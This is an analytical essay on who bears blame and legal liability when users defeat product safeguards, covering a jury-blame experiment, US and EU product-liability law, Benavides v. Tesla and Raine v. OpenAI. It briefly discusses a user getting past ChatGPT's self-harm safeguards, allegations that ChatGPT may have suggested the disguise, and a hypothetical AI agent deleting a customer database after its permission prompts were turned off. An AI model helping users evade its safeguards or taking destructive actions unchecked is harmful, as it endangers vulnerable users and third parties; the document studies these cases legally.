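Blaming an AI system also raises the question of who gets the blame instead when the system can't bear it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of unintended harm involving generative AI. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the AI, its user and the company that deployed it. About 36% of them gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told all participants that an AI can't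 legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

One participant had first given 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Dividing the AI's 15% among the others in proportion to their shares would have given the victim about 12%, the deployer 47% and the user 41%. The participant instead gave the victim 25%, the deployer 30% and the user 45%, so the deployer's share fell and the other two rose.

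Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage". Blame leaked to the victim or the user in 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, assuming the deployer should absorb all of the AI's share. The figure falls to 27% if all parties should absorb that share in proportion. The 73% figure depends on a moral view about deployers that the researchers don't fully commit to, so the 27% figure is better evidence of a bias. Even 27% may be too high, because some people change their answers when asked twice, and no comparison group answered twice without hearing the new information. The experiment also required the shares of blame to add up to 100%, so any blame taken off one party had to go to another.

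Neither Carro and Lagnado nor Nguyen and colleagues set out to compare users who defeated a safeguard with users who left it alone. An experiment that varied only whether the user defeated the safeguard would test more directly whether doing so draws people's attention away from the maker's own mistakes.

### Who is to blame in the four cases?

Five factors help divide responsibility more fairly than a rule based on who last acted freely. The user's knowledge and freedom mostly affect how much blame the user deserves. Others deserve more blame if they could foresee that users would defeat the safeguards, created the incentive to do so, or could easily have prevented the harm. The last factor resembles a proposal by the legal scholar Richard Posner, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to place responsibility on whoever could avoid a loss at the lowest cost. His proposal mainly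 concerns who should pay, but it also bears on blame, since neglecting an easy precaution is harder to excuse.

| | Machinist | Programmer | Driver | Adam Raine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the danger? | In general, but probably underestimated it | Knew the prompts were off, not what the agent would do | Knew the rule, perhaps not the risk | Doubtful |
| Acted freely? | Less so without a safe setup mode | Mostly | Yes | Doubtful |
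| Could others foresee it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | In general, yes |
| Who created the incentive? | Maker and employer | Mainly the developer | Partly the carmaker | No ordinary incentive |
| Who could prevent harm most cheaply? | Maker | Developer, or programmer on an isolated machine | Driver | Probably OpenAI |

If the machinist's machine has no setup mode, its maker and her employer probably deserve more blame than she does, because the maker could have solved the problem once for every machine it sold. She still owes some care to a visitor who walks past the open guard. If the machine has a good setup mode and she ignores it to save a few minutes, she deserves most of the blame. Her employer still deserves some if a supervisor knew and said nothing.

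The programmer can still be to blame for what follows from an authorised override, and much depends on where he used it. If he let the agent work unchecked on a live customer database instead of an isolated machine, he put people at risk who had no say in the decision, and he could easily have avoided this. The developer deserves more blame if its only alternative was a stream of prompts that people predictably stop reading, and less if it offered a better check and the programmer turned that off too. His firm shares the blame if it gave him access to the database without setting any rules for using agents.

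The driver has the weakest excuse of the three adults. No job required him to fool the monitor, and he could have prevented a crash by watching the road. He also put strangers at risk for his own convenience. False alarms and misleading advertising may explain why he did it, but they reduce his blame only slightly if he knew that he had to supervise the car. The carmaker can also be seriously to blame, for instance if it knew that drivers were fooling the monitor and could have fitted a better one at a modest price, but that would not reduce the driver's blame.

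The argument for blaming the user alone applies least to Raine's case. He was 16 and in crisis, so it is doubtful that his choices were as free and informed as Williams's conditions require. The safeguard existed to protect people in his position, so OpenAI's claim that his use of ChatGPT was unforeseeable is hard to accept. The company could more plausibly say that it did not foresee how he would disguise his intentions, but that defence would be much weaker if ChatGPT suggested the disguise. How much blame OpenAI deserves depends on disputed facts, above all whether it knowingly weakened its safeguards. The referrals to help that OpenAI cites count in its favour, but less so if it already knew that its safeguards could fail in long conversations.

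## What does product and workplace law say about bypassed safeguards?

American states disagree about whether a maker is liable when someone defeats its product's safeguard and a person gets hurt. New York protects makers from most claims about the design, even if they knew that customers were defeating the safeguard, but they may still be liable for failing to warn. In New Jersey, a jury can hold the maker liable if the maker should have foreseen the defeat and could have prevented the harm. In the EU, liability depends largely on whether the injured person or someone else defeated the safeguard. The leading American cases involve industrial machines, but the same doctrines matter in AI lawsuits such as *Benavides v. Tesla* and *Raine v. OpenAI*.

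### Six American doctrines

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and judges have developed much of it case by case. An injured person can usually claim that the maker was careless (negligence), that the product was defective no matter how careful the maker was (strict liability), or both. The two claims are nearly the same in design disputes, as the New York Appellate Division, Fourth Department, noted in *Arcangeli v Global Indus., Inc* (2025).

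A product has a design defect if its design is not reasonably safe. Courts weigh the likelihood and seriousness of an injury against the cost of preventing it and any usefulness the product would lose. A kitchen knife passes this test because a blunt one would be useless. A press that closes on a worker's hand may fail it if a cheap interlock would have stopped the press.

A well-designed product can still be defective if its maker fails to warn of a hidden danger that it knew or should have known about. The duty to warn extends to unintended uses that the maker could reasonably foresee. But a claim can fail if the injured person already understood the danger, because a warning would have made no difference.

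Misuse doesn't automatically excuse the maker either. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (1980), Chief Judge Cooke gives the example of a screwdriver. People use screwdrivers to open cans, so a manufacturer has to make the shank strong enough for that.

States differ most over modifications made after sale. In New York, a maker is not liable if its product was safe when sold and a later substantial modification caused the injury. In New Jersey, the maker can still be liable if it should have foreseen the modification.

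A superseding cause is a later act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability, usually because nobody could have expected it. Judge Fuchsberg, who dissented in *Robinson*, cites an old case in which the defendant gave a loaded gun to a young boy, who carelessly fired it at someone. The boy's carelessness didn't excuse the defendant, because it was what made handing him the gun dangerous. Courts can also decide that the injured person's own act was the only legal cause. New York Appellate Digest's *Distributor's and Seller's Motions for Summary Judgment* describes such a ruling about a man who lost several fingers reaching into a running meat grinder for a piece of cheese.

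Comparative fault reduces an injured person's damages by her share of the blame. If she has lost $300,000 and a jury finds her one-third to blame, she can recover $200,000. New York applies this rule even to someone who is mostly to blame. New Jersey generally denies damages to anyone who is more than half to blame, but it has a special rule for factory workers.

### Robinson: the maker knew about the hole

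Gerald Robinson was 17 and had worked at Plastic Jewel Parts for about three weeks when a plastic moulding machine closed on his hand in October 1971. The maker, Reed-Prentice, had fitted the machine with a safety gate and an interlock, so that the mould could close only while the gate was shut. But Plastic Jewel moulded beads onto a continuous nylon cord, which could not pass through the closed gate, so the company cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate's clear window. The interlock still detected a closed gate, but a worker could reach the mould through the hole.

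Reed-Prentice knew about this practice because its representatives had visited the factory before the sale and seen other machines with the same hole. Plastic Jewel had asked for a gate that suited its work, but Reed-Prentice refused to change the design and complained in a letter that the customer had "completely flaunted the safeties". An expert testified that either of two changes would have made the machine safe for moulding beads on a cord. According to Fuchsberg, controls that occupied both of the operator's hands would have cost $200, and a vertical gate $400 to $500. Even the gate would have added less than 2% to the machine's $28,000 price.

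The jury assigned 40% of the liability to Reed-Prentice and 60% to Plastic Jewel. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, reversed the judgment and dismissed the claim. Cooke reasoned that the machine was safe when Reed-Prentice sold it, because the accident could not have happened with the gate intact. A maker doesn't have to design safeguards that nobody can defeat, and it is not responsible for an alteration that destroys a key safeguard, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". Otherwise, Cooke feared, makers would in effect be liable for every injury their products caused.

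Under the reasoning of the German matrix, the gate had a serious fault, because the customer couldn't do its work with the gate intact. Cooke treated this as the customer's problem. That argument is good for a maker that sells a general-purpose machine without knowing how the buyer will use it, but much weaker for Reed-Prentice, which had seen the holes and sold Plastic Jewel another machine anyway. Fuchsberg thought Reed-Prentice was negligent both in supplying a machine it knew its customer would misuse and in failing to warn the workers.

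New York courts have also applied the rule to tampering with interlocks. In the Appellate Division case *Lovelace v. Ametek, Inc* (1985), the extractor was about 60 years old and somebody had disabled its locking device by welding it. The judges held that the maker would not be responsible even if it could have foreseen the tampering.

### Liriano: a duty to warn

Luis Liriano was also 17. He had worked in a grocery store's meat department for a week and had used its grinder only two or three times, without any instruction, when it caught his hand in September 1993. He lost the hand and his lower forearm. Somebody had removed the grinder's guard while the store, Super Associated, owned the machine.

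According to Judge Calabresi's opinion in *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation* (1998), Hobart sold the grinder in 1961 with a guard but no warning against using it unguarded. The company then learned that many customers were removing the guards, and in 1962 it began putting warnings on its grinders.

The trial judge dismissed Liriano's design claims, but the jury found that Hobart's failure to warn had caused the injury. Hobart appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. New York's lower courts disagreed about whether *Robinson* also ruled out claims about warnings, so the Second Circuit put the question to the state's highest court, the New York Court of Appeals. That court held in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp.* (1998) that a maker can be liable for failing to warn even where *Robinson* rules out a design claim.

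Three considerations help explain the difference:

- Warnings are cheap. It may be impossible to design a guard that nobody can remove, but a maker can print a label for very little. The New York Court of Appeals held that the reasons against making a manufacturer design for later modifications are weaker or absent when the claim is about a warning.
- Makers can warn after the sale. *Robinson* judges a design as of the time when the product left the maker's hands. Calabresi points out that under an earlier New York decision a maker may have to warn of dangers that it discovers later, for instance through reports of accidents.
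- A warning can tell people about a safer way to work. The Second Circuit's final decision in *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation* compares two road signs. One warns drivers of a steep hill, which they can see for themselves, while the other also directs them to a flatter road. Liriano may have known that meat grinders are dangerous without knowing that this one was supposed to have a guard and that he could ask for it.

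The maker's knowledge therefore matters more to a warning claim than to a design claim. In another New York case, a maker learned that an employer planned to disable a machine's safety devices. The Appellate Division held that a trial had to decide whether the maker had then adequately warned of the consequences.

Hobart also objected that Liriano had no evidence that a warning would have changed anything. A new teenage employee might have ignored a label or not dared to ask his boss for a guard. The Second Circuit replied that the failure to warn was negligent precisely because it makes such accidents more likely. Hobart therefore had to produce evidence that a warning would have made no difference, and it had not. The rule matters to injured workers, who can rarely prove what they would have done had they read a label.

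The jury had assigned 5% of the liability to Hobart and 95% to Super. In a second trial, a jury assigned one-third of the fault to Liriano. If the original split applies to the other two-thirds, Hobart's total share was about 3% and Super's was about 63%. A duty to warn can thus make a manufacturer liable even when a jury finds the employer overwhelmingly to blame.

A worker's experience can defeat a warning claim. In the Second Circuit's *Khusenov v. Prokraft Inc* (2024), butchers wanted the guard off a meat grinder because it slowed them down, and another employee spent 10 to 15 minutes cutting it off with a power tool. Isojon Khusenov, an apprentice butcher, later lost his right arm below the elbow when the machine caught his sleeve. His design claim failed under *Robinson*, and his warning claim failed because he had used such grinders four or five times a week and had testified that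 he knew the machine could cut off his fingers. The grinder also had a label warning against using it without the guard. The decision sets no precedent, but it suggests that *Liriano* gives little help to an experienced worker.

### When the safeguard itself is defective

*Robinson* protects a maker only if the product was safe when sold. In *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (2014), Judge Abdus-Salaam explains what happens when the safeguard may have been defective from the start.

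A farmer named Peter Smith bought a machine that drills holes for fence posts. A plastic shield covered part of its rotating shaft, but the shield often hit the ground during drilling and eventually broke beyond repair. Smith took it off and didn't buy another, although a replacement cost $40 and took at most half an hour to fit. He expected a new one to break as well. In 2004 Smith lent the machine to a friend. The friend's 16-year-old stepdaughter was helping him when the shaft caught her jacket and severed her arm.

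The jury awarded over $8.8 million. It assigned 30% of the liability to Smith, 3% to the stepfather and 67% to the companies that made, distributed and sold the machine. The New York Court of Appeals upheld the verdict. Abdus-Salaam distinguished Smith from Robinson's employer, which had cut through a working gate to suit its production. Smith had removed a shield that no longer protected anyone, and there was evidence that the makers should have tested it against the ground or used stronger material. In dissent, Judge Smith (no relation to the farmer) objected that the machine was perfectly safe with its shield on and that the farmer had ignored clear warnings. The dissent has a point about the $40 replacement, but the court left the jury free to blame the farmer for that, and the jury did so in assigning him part of the liability.

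Makers also lose *Robinson*'s protection if they deliberately build a product so that people can use it without its safeguard. The New York Court of Appeals allowed such a claim in 1986 over a forklift with a removable overhead guard. Under this exception, a software developer that provides a setting to turn off every permission prompt might find it hard to argue that a programmer who uses the setting has modified the product. A better defense would be that the setting is reasonable for expert users and that the developer clearly warned them.

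The maker also has to show that the product was safe to begin with. In *Arcangeli*, a farmer died in a grain auger, which moves grain with a rotating screw, after someone had removed its guards. The Fourth Department reinstated the claims because the company had not shown that the auger met the industry standards of its time. The ruling lets the case continue without finding the company liable.

### New Jersey: foreseeable alterations

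In *Soler v. Castmaster, Div. of HPM Corp* (1984), the Supreme Court of New Jersey held that a maker can be liable even after someone substantially alters its product. The case involved a machine that moulded molten metal. Originally, the operator started each cycle by pressing a button, and the machine had no safety gate or interlock. Manuel Soler's employer added a wire that, when a finished piece fell on it, restarted the machine, and a gate that was supposed to cut the power. Soler was clearing a jammed piece when the mould closed on his hand.

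Handler accepted that the employer's changes could count as substantial, because automatic operation created a different danger from manual operation. But the maker could still be liable if the lack of a gate and interlock contributed to the accident alongside those changes, or if the changes were foreseeable and the maker could have prevented or reduced the danger. The court sent *Soler* back for a jury to decide, so it did not find the maker liable.

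The machine in *Soler*, unlike the one in *Robinson*, had no safeguard when its maker sold it, and under *Hoover* a New York court might also let such a claim go ahead. Three of the seven New Jersey judges agreed only with the result. The states' real disagreement is over foreseeable changes. Handler's statement about them would probably have let Robinson's jury hold Reed-Prentice liable, but in New York the company won even though it knew such an accident could happen. New Jersey goes further by not requiring an injured person to prove that the maker had such knowledge. Under the New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions, the law assumes the maker knew, and the jury must decide whether it was reasonably careful given that knowledge.

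New Jersey is also more generous to factory workers who make mistakes. In *Green v. Sterling Extruder Corporation* (1984), the Supreme Court of New Jersey held that a worker's own carelessness does not rule out a claim for an injury from a defective machine in reasonably foreseeable use. The court made an exception for intentional or wilful acts, which may cover a worker who deliberately disables an interlock, even if she only meant to get on with her job.

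New Jersey's approach gives makers a reason to find out how customers use their machines. Under *Robinson*, by contrast, a maker can ignore what it learns about defeated safeguards when it designs its next machine, as long as the safeguard works when intact. But New Jersey's rule makes liability hard to predict, because a jury that has seen a badly injured worker may find almost any alteration foreseeable in hindsight.

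### The employer and the worker

Workplace law puts the main duty to keep safeguards working on the employer. In the United States, federal rules require employers to guard dangerous machine parts, and this duty continues after a worker removes a guard. An employer facing a penalty can argue that the worker's misconduct was unpreventable, but it must generally show that it had a suitable rule, taught it to staff, looked for violations and enforced the rule. That defence is hard to sustain if a supervisor saw the unguarded machine and said nothing.

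Workers' compensation insurance pays an injured employee's medical costs and part of their lost wages regardless of fault, and in return the employee usually can't sue the employer for negligence. A machinist who carelessly defeats a guard will therefore normally receive benefits, though some states reduce or refuse them for a wilful breach of safety rules. Since the insurance doesn't cover pain and suffering, injured workers often sue the manufacturer. Cooke recognised in *Robinson* that a worker may have no claim against the employer who made a safe machine dangerous, but didn't think this justified making the manufacturer pay.

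A manufacturer that has to pay can sometimes recover part of the money from the employer. Since 1996, New York has allowed this only for a list of grave injuries, such as the loss of several fingers, unless the employer had agreed to more in writing. New Jersey lifts the ban on suing employers if the employer committed an "intentional wrong". In *Laidlow v. Hariton Machinery* (2002), an employer had kept a machine's guard tied up for years and lowered it only when safety inspectors came. The state's Supreme Court let the injured worker take his claim against the employer to a jury.

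Workers who defeat safeguards risk warnings, dismissal and sometimes criminal penalties. American safety law requires employees to follow safety rules, but the federal regulator can't fine them for breaking those rules. The EU's 1989 directive on health and safety at work bars workers from arbitrarily disconnecting or removing safety devices, but the employer remains responsible even when a worker breaches this duty. Under Germany's criminal code, anyone who knowingly removes or disables a device that protects people from accidents can face up to two years in prison.

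An injured visitor, unlike an employee, can sue the employer, and in principle she can also sue the machinist who left the guard open.

### The EU's Machinery Regulation

In the EU, rules on how to build machines are separate from rules on compensation. The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) covers how to build them. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive that has many of the same requirements.

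The Regulation defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use of a machine in a way not intended in its instructions, but which may result from readily predictable human behaviour. Manufacturers must account for such misuse in their risk assessment. They must first remove or reduce hazards through the design, then add safeguards against those that remain, and only then rely on warnings. A manufacturer therefore can't use a warning in place of a guard that it could reasonably have fitted.

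Guards must not be easy to bypass. To reduce the incentive to bypass them, they must also obstruct the view of the work as little as possible and, where possible, allow workers to change tools and carry out maintenance without removing them. Reed-Prentice's gate would probably have failed these requirements if the company had sold the machine specifically for moulding beads on a cord.

The Regulation also covers software that performs a safety function, and it requires machines to collect evidence of interference with software important to their safety. National authorities enforce the Regulation, for example by ordering a manufacturer to correct a machine or take it off the market, but it doesn't itself provide compensation for injured workers. The EU's AI Act adds separate duties for some AI systems.

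### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) governs compensation for damage caused by defective products. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on the market or into service after that date. A 1985 directive still covers older products. Under both, an injured person must show a defect, damage and a causal link, but needn't show that the maker was careless.

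The new Directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on a user's device or online. It exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity. It doesn't treat mere information as a product, so it is arguable whether the Directive covers a chatbot's harmful advice.

The Directive also lets people claim only for certain losses: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. The programmer's firm therefore couldn't use it to claim for a customer database that his agent had deleted, and would have to rely on its contract with the developer or on other national law.

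A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, which can include misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances. The Directive's preamble mentions lapses of concentration by people using machinery and the foreseeable behaviour of children. Deliberately defeating a safeguard is harder to classify as this kind of misuse, but a badly designed guard may make it predictable.

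The Machinery Regulation can help injured workers prove that a machine was defective. If the machine fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred, the court must presume that it was defective, though the maker can try to disprove this. A worker who proves that the guard made setup impossible might therefore not have to prove separately that the public expects a better guard.

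The new rules also move away from *Robinson*'s focus on the moment of sale. A maker can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates within its control. The developer of an online chatbot keeps that control after launch, so it can't avoid liability simply because the chatbot was safe at first.

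Under Article 13, if a defect and a third party's act together cause damage, the third party's involvement doesn't reduce what the maker owes the victim. National law may let the maker recover some of the money from the third party. But a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the victim, or someone for whom the victim is responsible, was also at fault for the damage. The preamble illustrates the first case with a hacker who exploits a weakness in a product, and the second with a user who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the harm.

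This distinction protects victims from disputes between the people who harmed them. A worker who loses a hand because of both a defective guard and a reckless supervisor can claim full compensation from the maker, even if the supervisor can't pay. But the rule applies only if the product was defective, so the maker owes nothing if the guard was well designed and the supervisor alone caused the accident.

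### One accident under three rules

Suppose the machinist's machine is new. It has a working interlock but no warning about defeated interlocks. It also has no setup mode, which the maker could have added cheaply. Somebody fits a substitute actuator during setup and leaves it there. Two days later the machinist opens the guard to clear a jam, and the moving blade injures her hand. Her loss is 300,000 dollars or euros before insurance payments.

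In one version, she fitted the actuator herself. In the other, a colleague fitted it without telling her, and she expected the machine to stop when she opened the guard.

| | She defeated the guard | A colleague defeated it |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Design claim probably fails, and so does the warning claim | Design claim probably fails, but the warning claim may succeed |
| New Jersey | Design claim may succeed, unless her act was wilful | Design claim may succeed |
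| EU | Maker liable if the machine was defective, but perhaps for less | Maker liable for the full loss if the machine was defective |

New York law treats the design claim the same way in both versions. Calabresi cites a federal ruling that tying up an interlock switch with a rag or a piece of string was a substantial alteration, and a substitute actuator is hard to distinguish from that. The plaintiff could argue, as in *Hoover*, that the guard itself was defective because it prevented setup, but Robinson lost even though the gate in his case also prevented the customer's work.

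Who fitted the actuator matters more to the warning claim. If she did it herself, she knew the machine would run with the guard open and would have learned little from a label. If a colleague did it, a warning to test the interlock before reaching in might have saved her hand. A jury that found her 10% to blame for not looking would reduce her damages to at most $270,000.

In New Jersey, she could argue in both versions that the maker should have foreseen that someone would defeat the safeguard, because the machine had no setup mode. If a colleague fitted the actuator, her carelessness in reaching in shouldn't reduce the award, so she might recover the full $300,000. If she fitted it herself, the maker would argue that she acted wilfully and that the rule protecting factory workers doesn't apply.

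An EU court would first decide whether the machine was defective, and the missing setup mode would be strong evidence that it was. If the colleague had fitted the actuator, the maker would owe the full €300,000, however much the colleague or employer was to blame. If she had fitted the actuator herself and the court put 40% of the responsibility on her, she would receive €180,000. The court could refuse her claim if it considered her fault serious enough.

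If the same machine injured a visitor, the Directive would not reduce the visitor's claim against the manufacturer, whichever employee had fitted the actuator. Similarly, if a driver fooled a car's defective attention monitor and the car then hit a pedestrian, the driver's fault could reduce the driver's own claim against the carmaker, but not the pedestrian's.

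## What happens in court when an AI maker blames the user?

Blaming the user can reduce what an AI maker has to pay without freeing it from liability. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault for a fatal crash on the driver but ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla has appealed. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, OpenAI attributes a 16-year-old's death to his misuse of ChatGPT, but the California litigation over ChatGPT was still at an early stage in August 2026.

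### The crash in Key Largo

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator to reach 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

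McGee admitted his negligence from the start. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), he told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, and that he knew Autopilot didn't make the car self-driving. But he also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

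The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning of them and never applied its emergency brakes. Tesla said this was because McGee had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator. The victims' side replied that Autopilot was still on and the emergency functions should have been working.

### Did McGee defeat a safeguard?

McGee's case is mainly about override and inattention, and he didn't use any device to trick Autopilot. Pressing the accelerator was an authorised override, because Tesla designed the car to let drivers do it. About a minute before the crash, the screen displayed a message that the car would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. Reaching for the phone was inattention, which Autopilot's driver monitor was supposed to detect.

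The driver came closest to defeating a safeguard in how he handled lockouts. In the three months he owned the car, he had 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shut itself off because he wasn't paying attention. He often resumed the same trip soon afterwards with Autopilot back on. On the night of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from a second. But because the car's design let him start again so easily, it looks more as if the safeguard was weak than that he defeated it.

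A maker whose customer had deliberately fooled an attention monitor would have a stronger defence than Tesla did. The 23 strikeouts could help either side. They show that McGee persistently ignored warnings, and that the car recorded his misuse but Tesla did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

### Why the judge let a jury decide

Benavides's estate and Angulo made four claims against Tesla. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom dismissed two of them. She dismissed the manufacturing defect claim because the plaintiffs had no evidence that McGee's car differed from Tesla's intended design, and the negligent misrepresentation claim because they had not themselves relied on anything Tesla said. She let a jury hear the other two claims, for defective design and failure to warn, but decided only that a reasonable jury could find for the plaintiffs.

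The design claim had three parts:

- Autopilot worked on unsuitable roads. The owner's manual restricted its steering function to highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on a two-lane county road. General Motors' Super Cruise already had geofencing, which stops drivers from switching a system on outside approved roads. Federal accident investigators had recommended such limits to Tesla and five other carmakers after a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, and Tesla didn't respond.
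- The driver monitor did too little to keep drivers attentive.
- The car neither warned McGee nor braked, although it had detected the obstacles.

Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. The victims' own experts conceded that an attentive driver could have avoided it, that people also run that stop sign without Autopilot, and that McGee might have been distracted by his phone anyway.

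Bloom replied that a cause need not be the only one or even the main one. There was evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent, and McGee's testimony about his "copilot" suggested that he had become complacent too. If so, his carelessness resulted partly from the defect, and Tesla couldn't use it to escape liability altogether.

On the warning claim, Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn people about the danger of not watching the road, because that danger was obvious. Bloom thought the relevant danger was instead that of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and that Tesla's publicity could make that danger less obvious. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had said that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself.

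The car's screen told McGee to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. Bloom classed these messages as instructions, not warnings, because they didn't mention the risk of injury or death. The manual mentioned that risk, but McGee had never read it, and in Florida not reading the manual usually defeats a warning claim. Bloom left this point to the jury as well, because an expert had testified that the electronic manual was hard to access. McGee's failure to read it might have been partly Tesla's fault.

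### How the jury reached $243 million

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The jury valued the loss to Benavides's parents at $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and Angulo's loss at $70 million, according to Tesla's (2025) post-trial motion. Tesla owed only its share of each sum.

| | Loss | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's parents | $59 million | $19.47 million |
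| Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Total | $129 million | $42.57 million |

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the total to $242.57 million. McGee had already settled with the victims, so he was not a defendant, according to the car-complaints site's report *Benavides v. Tesla*.

Blaming McGee therefore saved Tesla about $86 million in compensation. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, the same argument would not have reduced what Tesla owed two bystanders harmed by a defective car.

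But the argument did not protect Tesla from punitive damages, which depend on how badly the maker behaved. In car cases, Florida requires victims to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. Bloom had let the jury consider punitive damages because investigators had warned Tesla about drivers using Autopilot where it wasn't designed to work, and there was evidence that Tesla could have prevented this but chose not to.

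It probably also mattered that the victims were bystanders. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot involved a driver who had been drinking, and the jury found Tesla blameless. Benavides and Angulo had done nothing wrong, so Tesla could blame only someone who wasn't in court. But the facts of the two trials are too different to show how much this affected the result.

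Tesla could have paid much less. Fortune (2025) reports that it had refused an offer to settle for $60 million.

### The arguments on appeal

Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. She held that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858), and outside groups were still filing briefs in July 2026.

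Tesla mainly argues that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. Florida judges a design by the technology available when the maker built the product, and Tesla says it tested the most advanced cars of 2019 and found that none could have avoided a collision at McGee's speed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other business groups joined, adds that extra safety features can have drawbacks. A car that brakes for objects outside its lane may also brake for hazards that don't exist, and may then be hit from behind.

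This answers the claim about braking well, but not the claim about roads. Super Cruise shows that a carmaker could already restrict where drivers used such a system. The business groups reply that few cars had this feature, so ordinary buyers would not have expected it. That reply matters under one of Florida's two tests for a defective design, which is based on consumer expectations. The other test depends on whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and a rare feature can be such an alternative.

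Causation seems to be the weakest part of the victims' case. If geofencing had kept Autopilot off, McGee could still have sped, dropped his phone and reached for it. The victims say he would have been more careful if he had known the car wasn't steering itself. This is plausible, but one of their experts, Mary Cummings, conceded that no study showed that Tesla drivers using Autopilot reach for dropped objects more often than drivers without such systems. Still, appeals courts don't usually retry the facts, so Tesla has to show that no reasonable jury could have found as this one did.

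Tesla also argues that the trial was unfair because the jury heard about Musk's predictions, other Autopilot crashes and the company's handling of data from McGee's car. If the appeals court agrees, it could order a new trial without deciding whether Autopilot was defective.

Tesla and its supporters warn that the verdict will discourage new safety features. The concern is reasonable, because a carmaker that offers no driver assistance can't face a claim that its driver assistance made people careless. But the victims asked for limits on where Autopilot worked and better checks on the driver, not for Tesla to withdraw it. The verdict gives carmakers a reason to provide those limits and checks.

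The punitive damages may be easier to challenge. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, and points out that the jury held the driver mainly responsible. Tesla relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, a February 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over Autopilot. Bloom found that case different because its record contained no evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it.

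Tesla argues that even if it deserves some punishment, Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation, and the US Constitution limits them in this case to an amount equal to the compensation.

| If the appeals court accepts | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The jury's award | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| A cap of three times Tesla's share | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
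| A cap equal to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages | $0 | $42.57 million |

The first cap would reduce the punitive damages only if the court applies it to Tesla's share of the $129 million. Three times the full amount is $387 million, far more than the punitive damages the jury awarded. The driver's share of the fault could therefore reduce the punitive damages too, even though they were meant to punish only Tesla's conduct.

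### What the Raines and OpenAI say

*Raine v. OpenAI* has produced allegations and denials but no verdict. Adam Raine's parents are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They claim that ChatGPT's design was defective, that OpenAI was negligent and failed to warn of the danger, and that it broke California's law on unfair business practices. Besides damages, they want the court to order age verification, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about self-harm.

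The Raines allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm but that ChatGPT never ended the conversations. They also allege that the company had weakened its rules on self-harm before he died. If they prove both, OpenAI will be in a position like Tesla's, because it had a record of the danger and didn't act on it.

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. It denies causing Adam's death and blames his misuse of the product, including his efforts to get past its safeguards. It says that he had shown signs of serious risk for years before he used ChatGPT. The company also cites several of its terms of use:

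- People under 18 need a parent's or guardian's consent.
- Users may not use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.
- Users may not bypass its protective measures.
- Users accept that they use it at their own risk and should not rely on its output as their only source of information.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was trying to find fault with everyone else, including Adam. He said the company had no explanation for how ChatGPT behaved in the last hours of Adam's life.

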